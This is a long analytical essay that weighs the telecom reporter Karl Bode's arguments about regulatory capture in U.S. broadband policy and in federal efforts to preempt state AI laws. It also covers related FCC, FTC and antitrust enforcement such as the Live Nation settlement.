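# Karl Bode on AI regulation, corporate power and regulatory capture

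## Who Karl Bode is and how telecom reporting shaped the argument

Karl Bode is a freelance reporter in Seattle who covers technology, telecom, media and consumer rights, and writes regularly for the technology-policy site Techdirt. Bode has spent most of a career covering American internet providers. That work convinced Bode that regulation goes wrong when dominant companies gain influence over the officials who are supposed to police them, and customers end up paying more for worse service. Bode's writing on AI applies the same view.

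In *Karl Bode's Techdirt Profile*, Bode (2026) also mentions helping to build the now-closed broadband site DSLReports.com, studying affordable broadband at the Institute for Local Self-Reliance, and writing the newsletter The Fine Print. The institute campaigns for locally owned networks, so Bode is partly an advocate on this subject. The Techdirt posts mix reporting with guesses about motive, sometimes within one sentence, and the guesses deserve less trust than the reporting.

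Regulatory capture happens when regulated firms steer a regulator or a law to serve their own interests. Sometimes they persuade officials to weaken a rule, and sometimes they ask for a new one because it will burden their rivals more than them. In telecom, for example, more than twenty states passed laws that ban or restrict broadband networks owned by towns and cities. Bode (2022) writes in *Just a Click Away* that the big providers were behind nearly all of these laws, and that lobbying groups supplied model bills.

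Consolidation means mergers and buyouts that leave a market with fewer and larger firms. The government broke up AT&T's telephone monopoly in 1984, and by 2005 the regional pieces had merged back into two giants, as Washington Monthly's *The Broadband Story Abundance Liberals Like Ezra Klein Got Wrong* (2025) recounts. Preemption means federal law overriding state law on the same subject. Barack Obama's 2008 campaign hinted at preempting the state bans on municipal networks, and Joe Biden's 2021 infrastructure plan promised to do it, but neither president followed through. (Preemption would have hurt the incumbents there, so it has no built-in tilt toward big companies.)

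Much of the argument draws on the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, which provides about $42.5 billion in federal grants to states under the 2021 infrastructure law. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, runs the program. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecom and broadcasting, produces the maps that determine where the money can go.

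### From monopoly to the monthly bill

Bode's fullest statement of the telecom argument is *Just a Click Away*, published in 2022 by the Copia Institute, a think tank linked to Techdirt. It starts with regional monopoly. The Institute for Local Self-Reliance estimated that 83 million Americans had only one choice of broadband provider, usually a cable company. Cable firms held about 70 percent of the fixed-line market and took 95 percent of the 2.95 million subscribers that providers added in 2021. Part of the reason, Bode says, is that upgrading a cable network costs far less than replacing old phone lines with fiber. Lobbying therefore doesn't account for all of the concentration.

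A provider whose customers can't leave has money to spend on lobbying and a position to protect, and it most wants the regulator to find that nothing is wrong. For decades the FCC took its coverage data from providers and counted a whole census block as served if one home in it could in theory get service. It also left prices off its map, which Bode says it did at the industry's request. When the paper came out, the FCC still defined broadband as 25 megabits per second (Mbps) down and 3 up. When the speed standard is low and the map overstates coverage, officials see little to fix. New competitors get no help, and the incumbent has no reason to cut prices or improve its customer service. Bode cites an average advertised U.S. price of $68.38 a month in 2020, higher than in Europe or Asia.

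The claim about bad maps is well supported, though not all the errors favoured the incumbents' account. In *Written Testimony of Blair Levin* (Levin, 2024), the telecom analyst who led the team behind the government's 2010 broadband plan told Congress that the map for a 2020 subsidy auction listed Apple's headquarters and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology campus as places without broadband. Such mistakes suggest carelessness more than regulatory capture.

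In Bode's account, officials repeatedly welcome a new technology as the cure for monopoly, then use it as a reason to leave the monopoly alone. Michael Powell, who chaired the FCC under George W. Bush, promoted broadband over power lines as the "great broadband hope" while deregulating the industry. The technology failed because of interference, and the long-range wireless standard WiMAX disappointed in much the same way. In a March 2026 post about expected telecom layoffs, Bode extended the point to AI, arguing that adding it to an industry that consolidation has already damaged usually produces "a badly automated broken industry".

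Many people reject the premise. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Dynamic Competition in Broadband Markets* (2024) restates the centre's view that the market is generally healthy, that the number of firms predicts little about how hard they compete, and that municipal networks often need heavy subsidy. Newer official figures support that side. The FCC (2026) reported that 96.9 percent of Americans can get 100/20 Mbps service from a ground-based fixed network, and that 77 percent have three or more fixed options at that speed. Without satellite, the 77 percent falls to 43.4 percent. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether Starlink, Elon Musk's satellite service, counts as a competitor to cable. Bode thinks it is too congested and expensive to count.

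The FCC also reported that prices for the most popular fixed plans fell 6 percent in a year. That counts against a theory of rising prices, although the release links to industry associations' trackers for its price data, and prices can still be high while they fall. The same release lists $130 billion in approved deals as an achievement, but Bode would see most of that as consolidation.

### The gigabit goal

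One FCC decision is small enough to check the argument against. Section 706 of the Telecommunications Act of 1996 requires the agency to report every year on whether advanced service is reaching all Americans "in a reasonable and timely fashion", so it needs a minimum speed for service to count. In 2024 it set that benchmark at 100 Mbps down and 20 up, and added a long-term goal of 1,000 down and 500 up, which it called a "guidepost", as Ars Technica recounted in *FCC abolishes gigabit speed goal, suggesting it is unfair to slower technologies*. On August 14, 2026, the FCC kept the benchmark and abolished the goal, which had been ten times the benchmark for downloads and twenty-five times for uploads.

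In a draft notice circulated in July 2025, the FCC proposed dropping the goal, arguing that the statute doesn't mention one. In the final order, which Bode quotes in Techdirt's *Trump FCC Weakens U.S. Broadband Speed Goals* (2026), the agency adds that a goal could appear to breach its duty to be "technologically neutral", and that nobody can predict long-term changes in technology or in what consumers want. In *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr* (2026), Carr presented the report as a return to what Congress had asked for.

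Bode says the official reason is false and the real one is that a gigabit goal would embarrass Starlink, which will struggle to reach such speeds. He says dropping the goal also helps cable companies like Comcast, whose upload speeds have lagged for years.

"False" seems too strong. The statute contains no speed figure, but the FCC still keeps a speed benchmark, so the lack of a figure isn't decisive. The agency can fairly reply that it needs a benchmark, but not a goal, to answer Congress's question. The neutrality argument is weaker. A speed target applies equally to every technology, and although some technologies miss it, some also miss the 100/20 benchmark.

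Bode's explanation holds up better for Musk than for Comcast. *The 2026 FCC Broadband Report* (2026), a post on the broadband industry blog POTs and PANs, says that every kind of provider except fiber hated the goal, but that cable companies are on course to largely meet it. Satellite and wireless firms had more reason to object. Even for them, Bode shows only who gains. His post cites no filing or meeting that connects Starlink to the decision, and Carr had disliked the goal from the start, which fits ordinary deregulatory conviction just as well. In a March 2026 post on call centers, Bode asserts "with 100% certainty" that Carr never does anything simply because it serves the public. Someone who holds that view will read every decision Carr makes as capture, so Bode's reading of this one adds little evidence.

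The agency's omissions support Bode better. According to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Pleased With Pace of Broadband Deployments*, the FCC also declined to consider whether people can afford the service, and its only Democrat, Anna Gomez, objected to dropping the long-term speed goal. Leaving out price and long-term speed makes it easier to conclude that all is well.

There is also a precedent from a Democratic FCC. Around 2010 the agency adopted a technologically neutral subsidy plan that paid for service as slow as 4 Mbps, while the accompanying national plan aimed to bring most Americans 100 Mbps by 2020. Washington Monthly attributed the low threshold partly to lobbying by phone, satellite and wireless companies, and partly to a consultants' cost model that badly overestimated the price of rural fiber. The FCC offered the ten largest phone companies more than $10 billion, and most of the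 networks that the wider program supported were obsolete by the end of the decade. So low thresholds do benefit incumbents, under either party. But the 100 Mbps goal changed little, which suggests that abolishing the gigabit goal matters less than Bode implies.

### Klein's rival diagnosis

The best-known competing account of slow broadband comes from the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein, who wrote *Abundance* (2025) with the journalist Derek Thompson. They argue that Democrats have piled up so many procedures that government can no longer build things. BEAD was Klein's favourite example. On Jon Stewart's podcast in March 2025, he read out the program's fourteen stages, including letters of intent, planning grants, five-year plans, initial and final proposals, and, in between, rounds of challenges to the maps. By then, three of the 56 states and territories had finished.

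Klein's explanation applies well beyond telecom. Klein (2025), in *You Try to Build Anything, and You’re Stepping into Quicksand*, points out that Medicare began covering people a year after Lyndon Johnson signed it into law in 1965, while the drug prices it gained the power to negotiate in 2022 would not take effect until 2026. Each review has a sensible purpose, but together the reviews take longer than a presidency.

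Bode answered in April 2025 with two posts. Techdirt's *Jon Stewart And Ezra Klein Help GOP Paint Infrastructure Bill Broadband Grants* concedes that BEAD's rules were cumbersome, then explains the reasons for them. An earlier FCC program, the Rural Digital Opportunity Fund, had relied on bad maps and accepted bidders who could not deliver, many of whom defaulted. To avoid a repeat, Congress took BEAD away from the FCC and had the whole country remapped first. In Techdirt's *ARPA Is Delivering The ‘Abundance’ Ezra Klein Claims To Be Looking For* (2025), Bode argues more generally that the main culprit behind bad regulation is "corruption and regulatory capture", and that progressive reformers are much less to blame.

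On the map, the record favours Bode. Congress passed the infrastructure law in November 2021, and NTIA could not divide the money among the states until June 2023. Levin told Congress that this wait took up more than half of the program's life to that point. Washington Monthly, which interviewed nearly two dozen officials and experts, traced the poor maps to more than a decade of industry lobbying. It also found that Senate negotiators, not the White House, had insisted on running the program through the states. (The magazine's editors have long blamed monopoly for failures like this one, and critics called the article revisionist. In Broadband Breakfast's *Who’s to Blame for BEAD?*, Andrew Long of the Free State Foundation objects that the law's purpose was to reach unserved homes, and that funding rivals to existing private networks would discourage investment.)

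Still, a rule that no money can be paid out until a new map exists is a procedure. Congress could have allocated the funds on a rough estimate, as it did that same year for a smaller fund, the Treasury's $10 billion Capital Projects Fund, which used a simple formula and had awarded over 98 percent of its money by September 2024. Bode cites the broader rescue act, known as ARPA, as proof that Democrats could deliver, with $25 billion going to broadband. But he also says that ARPA had far fewer restrictions than BEAD, which is more or less Klein's point. Levin complicates both arguments by noting that the Treasury fund only had to make progress, whereas BEAD had to reach every remaining home, which is much harder to plan.

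People who ran or supported BEAD have since conceded more to Klein than Bode does. In Broadband Breakfast's *Feinman* (2025), former program director Evan Feinman says there was "no particular reason" to make Louisiana's broadband chief write paragraphs about following federal labor law, and that NTIA spent months going back and forth with states over compliance paperwork. Gigi Sohn, a consumer advocate whom Biden had nominated to the FCC, called NTIA "nitpicky". State officials told Washington Monthly that they spent little time on such requirements and most of their time drawing up the project areas. Both accounts could be true if states wrote the paperwork quickly but NTIA took a long time to approve it. Either way, telecom lobbyists didn't make NTIA quibble over labor paragraphs, and Bode's account does little to explain delays that an agency causes itself.

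A larger problem with Klein's account is that excess procedure can't explain the results of the 2010s. Washington spent about $50 billion on rural broadband that decade, and as many as 42 million people still lacked service in 2020. Several of those programs failed because they were rushed. The 2020 auction awarded subsidies without much checking, and the defaults followed. Capture explains those years better, because money went to incumbents for slow networks and the maps hid the result. Klein later accepted that congressional Republicans had insisted on parts of the fourteen stages, but he treated this as one more example of delay and did not ask which companies wanted those parts.

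The Trump administration then removed many of the rules that Klein's allies had mocked. It froze BEAD in early 2025 and issued new terms on June 6, after almost every state had taken applications, according to POTs and PANs' *What Happened to Accelerated BEAD?* (2026). States had to redo much of the work under terms that favoured the cheapest bid, often satellite. In *Ezra Klein stories*, Bode (2026) counted only a handful of connected homes in July 2026 and asked why Klein had gone quiet. Bode's answer was that the abundance movement had always been "an influence campaign by affluent centrists". That is a guess about motive, and it does not fit well with Klein's column, in which he praises a plan that includes attacks on concentrated corporate power and warns that Musk stood to gain from attacks on BEAD.

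The shift to satellite is also less complete than Bode's talk of a hijacking suggests. Techdirt's *Trump, Musk, Lutnick, and Bezos Hijacked Infrastructure Bill Broadband Grant Money* (2026) focuses on Nebraska, where fiber's share is about 9 percent, but gives the national average as 62 percent. Cheaper bids did leave about $20 billion in "non-deployment funds", the BEAD money that remains after network construction is paid for. The states and the administration are now fighting over that money, which the administration has also used as leverage against state AI laws.

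## Federal attempts to stop states from regulating AI

Since May 2025, Republicans in Congress and the White House have repeatedly tried to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws. The first attempt was the state AI law moratorium, a ten-year ban on enforcement that the House passed on May 22, 2025, as part of a budget bill. Bode wrote three Techdirt posts about it that June and July. It fell within his beat as a telecom reporter because the Senate version used BEAD broadband grants to make states comply.

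According to Frazier and Thierer's (2025) *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, a guide from the free-market R Street Institute, the House text covered AI models, AI systems and "automated decision systems". The last category included any statistical process whose score or recommendation materially influences a human decision. States could still have enforced laws that treated AI the same as other technology doing a comparable job. For example, a general ban on deceptive business practices would have survived, but a rule requiring only AI companies to carry out impact assessments might not have.

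The Senate can pass budget bills of this kind by simple majority, so supporters didn't need the 60 votes usually needed to end a filibuster. However, the Senate's Byrd rule excludes provisions that have little to do with the budget, and a plain ban on state laws was easy to challenge under that rule. In June, Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, turned the ban into a condition on federal grants, which is easier to defend as a budget measure. His first version, covered by Ars Technica in *Ted Cruz bill* (2025), would have denied all BEAD money to any state that enforced a law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI.

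### Bode's case against the moratorium

In Techdirt's *Republicans Plan To Steal Billions In Already-Awarded Broadband Grant Money From States*, the first of the three posts, Bode argues that companies are already misusing AI, for instance by denying Medicare coverage to elderly people and rushing chatbots into mental health care. He thinks federal agencies do nothing about it because court rulings, executive orders and regulatory capture have disabled them, and that companies went after state power because the states are the last source of oversight. He concedes that few people want burdensome or "badly written" rules that hold back innovation or entrench monopolies.

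Bode gives too little weight to his concession that a bad state law can lock in a monopoly. Removing such a law could help smaller firms, so support for preemption isn't always a sign of capture. Bode still calls a blanket ban "ignorant corruption", presumably because it would remove good laws along with bad ones.

In the June 25 Techdirt post *GOP Moves Forward With Plan To Pull Billions In Broadband Grants*, Bode also calls it ironic that Republicans were hurting their old allies in "big telecom", who stood to lose billions in subsidies, to help their supposed enemies in "big tech". Bode means this as a joke at the party's expense, but it's also awkward for a theory of capture, because even if corporate influence decides policy, one still has to explain why one industry's interests beat another's.

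Bode also writes that the ban would cover "any oversight", even basic environmental standards for data centers, and mentions pollution from a Memphis site run by Musk's AI company, xAI. His claim seems too broad. The House text would probably have allowed an ordinary air pollution rule, because such a rule applies to polluters whether or not they run AI.

Bode argues that courts have repeatedly stopped the federal government from forbidding states to protect consumers after giving up that role itself. The main precedent involved the FCC, which gave up its authority over net neutrality (the principle that providers must treat all internet traffic equally) and then tried to block state net neutrality laws. Such rulings are a good argument against an executive order but a poor one against the moratorium, because they limit what agencies can do, and Congress has much more freedom to preempt state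 law.

### How much broadband money was at risk

Cruz had trouble winning over his own party, and he narrowed the plan. The new version added $500 million to BEAD and, according to Cruz, applied the AI condition only to that money. Bode's June 25 post describes states losing their share of $45 billion and doesn't mention the narrower version, though a reader did in the comments.

Whether Cruz was right depends on the bill's wording. In *The AI Moratorium*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock and Arnold (2025) agree with him that one clause applied the condition only to money made available after the bill became law. But another clause let the Commerce Department "deobligate" a state's "grant funds", or cancel its legal commitment to provide them, if the state broke the moratorium. This applied however long ago the state had received the funds. A state that accepted even a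 little of the $500 million and later broke the moratorium by accident could therefore lose its entire BEAD grant.

Turning down the new money reduced a state's risk but didn't eliminate it, because Commerce could take back the state's old grant for another reason, such as poor performance, and attach the AI condition when it gave the money out again.

The committee's senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell, went further in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, arguing that every state would have to certify compliance before passing its existing grant on to the companies building the networks, even if it wanted none of the new money. No state had yet passed on any of its grant, so she counted all $42.45 billion as at risk. Her example was Utah, which had a $317 million allocation and a law requiring businesses to disclose when customers are dealing with generative AI.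 Cantwell wrote the fact sheet to defeat the provision. Bullock and Arnold, however, thought the moratorium bound only states that took new money.

So Cruz's denial was wrong, and Bode was right that existing grants were in danger. But under the narrower version, a state would not have lost its grant simply for regulating AI, unless Cantwell's reading was correct. Split evenly among 56 states and territories, $500 million is about $9 million each. A state like Utah would have had a strong reason to refuse $9 million if accepting it put $317 million in danger.

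Bode's phrase "already awarded" could also mislead, because the states had their allocations but most were still waiting for NTIA to approve their final plans.

Bode didn't raise the further risk of private lawsuits. Bullock and Arnold concluded that private parties could probably sue states directly to enforce the moratorium, since the Supreme Court had allowed such suits under a similarly worded airline law. If they were right, even a lenient Commerce Secretary couldn't have protected a state that had taken the money.

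### The 99–1 vote

On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium. Cruz voted against his own plan, and only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it. In Techdirt's *Ted Cruz's Dumb Plan To Punish States That Regulate AI*, Bode gives AT&T much of the credit. The company expected BEAD subsidies, and Bode says it drove the opposition of Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican and longtime AT&T ally. Blackburn had worked with Cruz on a compromise that later collapsed.

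Bode offers little evidence for this beyond the alliance and AT&T's interest in the money. The provision also had plenty of enemies outside telecom. The Senate Commerce Committee's *New Cruz Budget Reconciliation Bill Same as the Old Cruz Budget Reconciliation*, a release from Cantwell, lists 40 state attorneys general, 260 state lawmakers, the conservative Heritage Foundation, the Teamsters union and the National Association of Evangelicals. It also lists the AI company Anthropic, so the industry wasn't united behind the ban. AT&T may well have lobbied, but the moratorium could have failed without it. (The margin exaggerates the opposition, since Cruz joined the majority only after he had lost.)

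### The December 2025 executive order

Trump and congressional Republicans revived the idea within months. On November 18, Trump called for "one Federal Standard", and Republicans in Congress considered adding a moratorium to the annual defense bill, according to IAPP's *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam*. On December 11, Trump instead signed an executive order directing the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws. The order also directed the Commerce Department to deny BEAD non-deployment funds to states with "onerous" AI laws, as far as federal law allowed.

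The order threatened less broadband funding than Cruz's first plan. Broadband Breakfast's *Uncertain Reactions to the Executive Order on AI and BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (2025) explained that the order left alone the grants for building networks and targeted only the leftover money, an estimated $21 billion. But LawAI, the institute that had analysed the moratorium, noted that the order also required every federal agency to check whether it could withhold its discretionary grants.

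Mike Masnick, not Bode, wrote Techdirt's response to the signed order. *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That's Legal* (2025) points out that an executive order instructs federal employees and can't cancel a state law. Masnick mostly agrees, though, that a single federal solution would be better than piecemeal state rules, provided Congress passes it. Ten days before the signing, Techdirt's *Trump Withholding Billions In Grants From States That Engage In Corporate Oversight* (2025) had attacked the draft with much the same argument as Bode's June posts, describing "regulating AI" as cover for banning all oversight of corporate power. The order's funding condition was narrower, applying to states with AI laws.

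Some evidence suggests that industry influenced the order. Transformer's *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI* reported that one of the draft's legal theories, that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, closely resembled an argument the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had published in September. That is a closer link than any Bode found between Starlink and the FCC's gigabit decision. Still, government lawyers seeking to challenge state laws might have chosen the Commerce Clause without help.

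The funding threat has a weak legal basis. McGrail (2026) explains in *The AI Preemption Executive Order's BEAD Strategy Faces Steep Legal Hurdles* that the BEAD statute sets each state's share by formula, has NTIA review the state's spending plan, and requires the agency to redistribute unused money by the same formula. NTIA can reject a plan that isn't in "the public interest". The administration's theory seems to be that AI increases demand for fast networks, so a state that burdens AI undermines BEAD. McGrail replies that NTIA's power covers the spending plan, not the state's other laws, and that the administration's logic would also let NTIA punish a state for regulating cryptocurrency. Courts also expect Congress to be clear when it attaches conditions to state grants, and the BEAD statute never mentions AI.

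McGrail works for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, but he doesn't accept every argument against the order. States might argue that the threat is unconstitutionally coercive. The Supreme Court has struck down a threat to more than 10 percent of a state's budget, but McGrail estimates that the most exposed states would lose roughly 2 to 3 percent. States may also struggle to get a ruling at all. Congress gave one court in Washington exclusive power to hear challenges to NTIA's BEAD decisions, and told it to uphold them unless it finds corruption, fraud or similar misconduct. The Decoder's *Trump's AI plan could affect his own voters* reported that Dean Ball, who had worked on the administration's AI plan, gave the order a 30 to 35 percent chance of succeeding legally.

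Lawsuits can put pressure on states to weaken their AI laws even without a court victory. xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which required developers to guard against discrimination in areas such as housing and hiring. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced it with a weaker law based on notices to consumers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The lawsuits may have sped up the change, but Governor Jared Polis had reservations about the original law from the start. In August 2025, months before the order, he called a special session to consider amending it.

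Bode wrote about the leftover money again in August 2026, in Techdirt's *Trump Admin Hijacked $21 Billion In Taxpayer Money Earmarked For Internet Access* (2026), but didn't discuss the AI condition. He argued that the law requires the money to go to the states, which fits McGrail's account of the formula. He also guessed that the administration hoped people would forget about the money so that cronies could pocket it. POTs and PANs' *Broadband Shorts September 2026* (2026) reported that NTIA unexpectedly told states in September that they could use some of the money for another round of network grants. This is evidence against Bode's guess, at least for the part NTIA released.

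### The same lever against net neutrality

A separate BEAD condition is better evidence that the administration wanted to weaken more than AI laws. In October 2025, NTIA's head, Arielle Roth, said that companies taking part in the program would be exempt from state net neutrality laws and from state price caps for low-income customers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Roth* (2025). These rules govern broadband providers and have nothing to do with AI, so the condition supports Bode's view that the administration is protecting companies from state oversight generally. It is also easier to defend than the AI condition because the laws concern broadband, though Community Networks' *Experts* reported that some legal analysts doubted it too.

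California had the most to lose, because it has the country's strongest net neutrality law. Slashdot's *Will California Gut Its Net Neutrality Law to Comply with Trump Admin* (2026) summarised a September 2026 Ars Technica report that the state might gut that law to get its grant. Dayen (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections* that accepting the grant would stop the state from enforcing its internet rules for 14 years. The advocacy group Public Knowledge put the possible cost to Californians at up to $16 billion through 2040.

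In July 2025, Bode predicted that states forced to choose between broadband money and AI oversight would "definitely" take the money. California was the last state to accept its share, $1.4 billion meant to connect 270,000 people, but it challenged the conditions at the same time, Johnson (2026) reported on November 3 in *California accepts big broadband money from Trump*.

### The case for one national rule

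A company that offers the same AI model in every state has to satisfy every state's rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Much of the cost of complying with a law is fixed. A startup needs a lawyer to read it just as Google does, but has far less revenue to pay for one. Frazier and Thierer cite two bills then pending in New York and Illinois, each with its own reporting rules and outside audits. Bode ought to find this worrying, because fifty sets of rules could drive out small firms and add to the consolidation he blames for many other problems.

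State laws can also conflict. At a panel on December 1, 2026, CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, pointed to laws that require online services to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they can use to do it. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports his warning that some services might leave states where compliance becomes too hard. Schruers also expects states to define AI products differently, which could leave companies unsure which rules apply to them.

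The argument from interstate commerce is about who bears the cost. If California changes how a company trains its model, users in Texas get the changed model too, although they can't vote in California. The Constitution lets Congress deal with this kind of problem, and Frazier and Thierer list cases where it has, including airlines, trucking and banking. In the 1990s Congress also limited state control of telecom and state taxes on internet access without writing a new federal rulebook to replace them. They credit that restraint with helping the internet grow. (The telecom example has a catch. The 1996 law forbade states to stop "any entity" from offering service, yet it didn't prevent the state restrictions on municipal networks.)

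In *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, a Carnegie Endowment study, Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) accept part of this argument. They think developing large models is a national business, and that federal rules make the most sense there. But they found that when Congress overrides state laws, it usually puts a federal rule in their place. For example, when food companies feared having to follow many different state rules on nutrition labels, Congress wrote tough national standards and let the states enforce them. The moratorium included no federal rule to replace the state laws.

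As of September 2025, they also found little of the chaos that industry feared. Most state AI laws dealt with particular uses, such as sexual deepfakes and political advertising, and the pending bills on advanced models mostly proposed similar transparency rules for major developers. This weakens the argument about startups, but the evidence is more than a year old, and Connecticut has since passed a broad AI law despite CCIA's request for a veto.

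Nobody has measured the total cost of the patchwork of state AI laws well. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), CCIA estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The estimate depends on CCIA's assumptions about how quickly adoption would rise and how productive it would make people. It is of little use for estimating what compliance costs a small company.

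State politicians from both parties want to keep their powers. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, told the December panel that Washington should handle catastrophic risks and leave deepfakes, fraud and children's safety to the states. He objected even to a three-year preemption clause in a federal proposal, because "three years is a lifetime in AI". Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, wants Congress to match the strongest state protections and let courts resolve direct conflicts between state and federal law. Butler's approach wouldn't help a company facing conflicting rules from two states, which is the problem Schruers described.

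The main House bill has moved toward Butler's position. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, which excludes most startups. As introduced, it would have stopped states from adding new duties for AI developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On November 19 Trahan published an outline that would replace this with "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would remain in force. Democrats take control of the House in January. Trahan hasn't released the full text, and much will depend on who decides whether a state law is more protective.

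## Weak and selective federal enforcement

Bode looks to the states because he thinks federal agencies have mostly stopped protecting the public. He also thinks they go after companies and critics the administration dislikes. In a June 2026 Techdirt post, Bode says the administration wants to destroy most corporate oversight while using regulators to censor speech and reward cronies. His usual example is Carr, who often says the FCC lacks the power to police telecom giants. Yet in March 2026 Carr warned broadcasters they could lose their licences over "hoaxes" in their coverage of the Iran war. Bode pointed out that the FCC hasn't refused to renew a licence in decades and would probably lose in court if it tried.

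A weak agency can still threaten the targets of its investigations. A consumer rule has to survive a legal challenge before it helps anyone, but an investigation costs its target money immediately, even if the agency would eventually lose.

### The FTC's rules and targets

Much of Bode's evidence concerns the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair or deceptive business practices and shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department. In late 2024, under Lina Khan, Joe Biden's appointee as chair, the FTC adopted a "click to cancel" rule that required companies to make cancelling a subscription as easy as signing up. A federal appeals court struck the rule down in July 2025, days before it was due to take effect. Bode sees the ruling as part of an effort to make regulators "toothless, decorative".

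The court's stated reason was narrower: the FTC had not published the preliminary economic analysis required for any rule that would affect the economy by more than $100 million a year. The agency had skipped this step because it expected a smaller effect. Techdirt's *U.S. Consumer Protection Is Dead* argues that the judges would otherwise have found some other procedural fault, but nobody can check that claim. The FTC remained free to do the analysis and adopt the rule again, so the ruling is weak evidence about what the agency's current leaders want.

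Some of the FTC's weakness also predates this administration. In 2021 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled that the agency couldn't use Section 13(b) of its founding statute to recover money for consumers. PYMNTS reported that Commissioner Mark Meador, a Trump appointee, argued for restoring that power at a hearing in April 2026. His position is hard to reconcile with a plan to make the agency powerless.

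The FTC has also sued large companies. In April 2025 it accused Uber of charging people for Uber One subscriptions without consent and making them hard to cancel. Techdirt's *FTC, Hoping To Prop Up Admin Myth They Still Care About Consumer* suggests that the FTC targeted Uber because it competes with Musk's Tesla, and that the agency keeps older cases against big tech companies for "leverage". But the post says that Uber and its chief executive had given $2 million to Trump's inauguration fund, which evidently didn't protect them. The complaint also concerned conduct that the click-to-cancel rule would have banned.

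The FTC's actions on speech are better evidence of selective enforcement. It investigated Media Matters, a liberal group that criticises conservative media, until a judge blocked its demand for records in August 2025. An appeals court upheld the block that October, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker (2025). In 2026 another judge blocked similar demands on the World Professional Association for Transgender Health, and a month later the FTC sued the group in a different court, Masnick reported. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also wrote to Apple's chief executive to complain that the company wasn't promoting enough conservative media. In *Trump's FTC Chairman Sends a Threatening Letter to Apple*, Nicastro (2026) called the letter part of a "crusade against free speech". Nicastro writes for the libertarian magazine Reason, so this criticism isn't confined to people who share Bode's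 politics. Bode tends to describe the courts as partners in the project, but judges stopped two of these efforts, at least for a time.

The FTC has also lost much of its independence. Trump fired its two Democratic commissioners in March 2025, and in June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld his power to do so in *Trump v. Slaughter*, overruling a 1935 precedent. Tech Policy Press' *The Supreme Court's Decision in Trump v. Slaughter Is Misguided* argues that the ruling changes little. *Same as the Old Boss*, an analysis by the law firm Weil, agrees that the White House already had a lot of influence over the agency, but adds that the old protection from removal may have given commissioners from the party out of power a voice. Without them, nobody inside the commission has much reason to object in public when a case looks political.

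### The Live Nation settlement

Live Nation promotes concerts, runs venues and owns Ticketmaster. An antitrust scholar interviewed by the Harvard Gazette (2026) said that being in all three businesses helps the company keep competitors out. For example, a rival ticket seller needs contracts with venues, but venues need the tours Live Nation promotes and may fear losing them if they drop Ticketmaster.

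The Justice Department and 40 state attorneys general sued Live Nation in 2024, and the Biden administration asked for a breakup. On March 8, 2026, about a week into the trial, Trump's Justice Department told the court that it had settled without one. According to OPB's *Justice Department and Live Nation reach settlement over illegal monopoly case* (2026), the deal would cap Ticketmaster's service fees at 15 percent at amphitheaters that Live Nation controls and let other sellers handle up to half the tickets there. It would also add eight years to an existing court order that bars Live Nation from threatening to withhold concerts from venues that reject Ticketmaster.

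Bode described the $280 million in the Live Nation settlement as civil penalties, which makes the deal sound tougher than it was. Axios' *How much you'd save on concerts with the Live Nation settlement* (2026) reported that none of the money went to the Justice Department. Live Nation set it aside for the states' claims, and a critic said it equaled about four days of the company's 2025 revenue. Bloomberg Government's *Live Nation Reaches DOJ Settlement in Antitrust Case* reported that the company would pay the full $280 million only if every state joined.

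Bode's main objection was that the deal left the monopoly in place. Live Nation's history supports him. Barack Obama's Justice Department let the company buy Ticketmaster in 2010 in return for promises about its conduct, and Trump's first administration settled with it again in 2019. A former antitrust official argues in Bloomberg Government's *State AGs Took Live Nation Case to Finish Line for Music Lovers* that neither settlement worked. The case is a good example of weak enforcement under both parties.

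In Axios' *The emerging MAGA antitrust model* (2026), a senior official defended the new Live Nation settlement by saying the Justice Department was willing to bring cases but that "this administration wants deals". Bloomberg Government's *Live Nation’s DOJ Settlement Is Good Deal for States, Consumers* gave a more detailed defence, arguing that the settlement guaranteed changes, with a $5 million penalty for each violation, while a trial risked defeat or years of appeals. The risk of defeat turned out to be smaller than this suggests, as more than two dozen states carried on without the department and won in April. The concern about appeals has proved more justified. *AGs Win Over Live Nation Leaves DOJ Watching From the Side* reported that lawyers expected the states to ask for a breakup. However, Live Nation promised to appeal any final loss, and in August the states were still waiting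 for the judge to decide on remedies.

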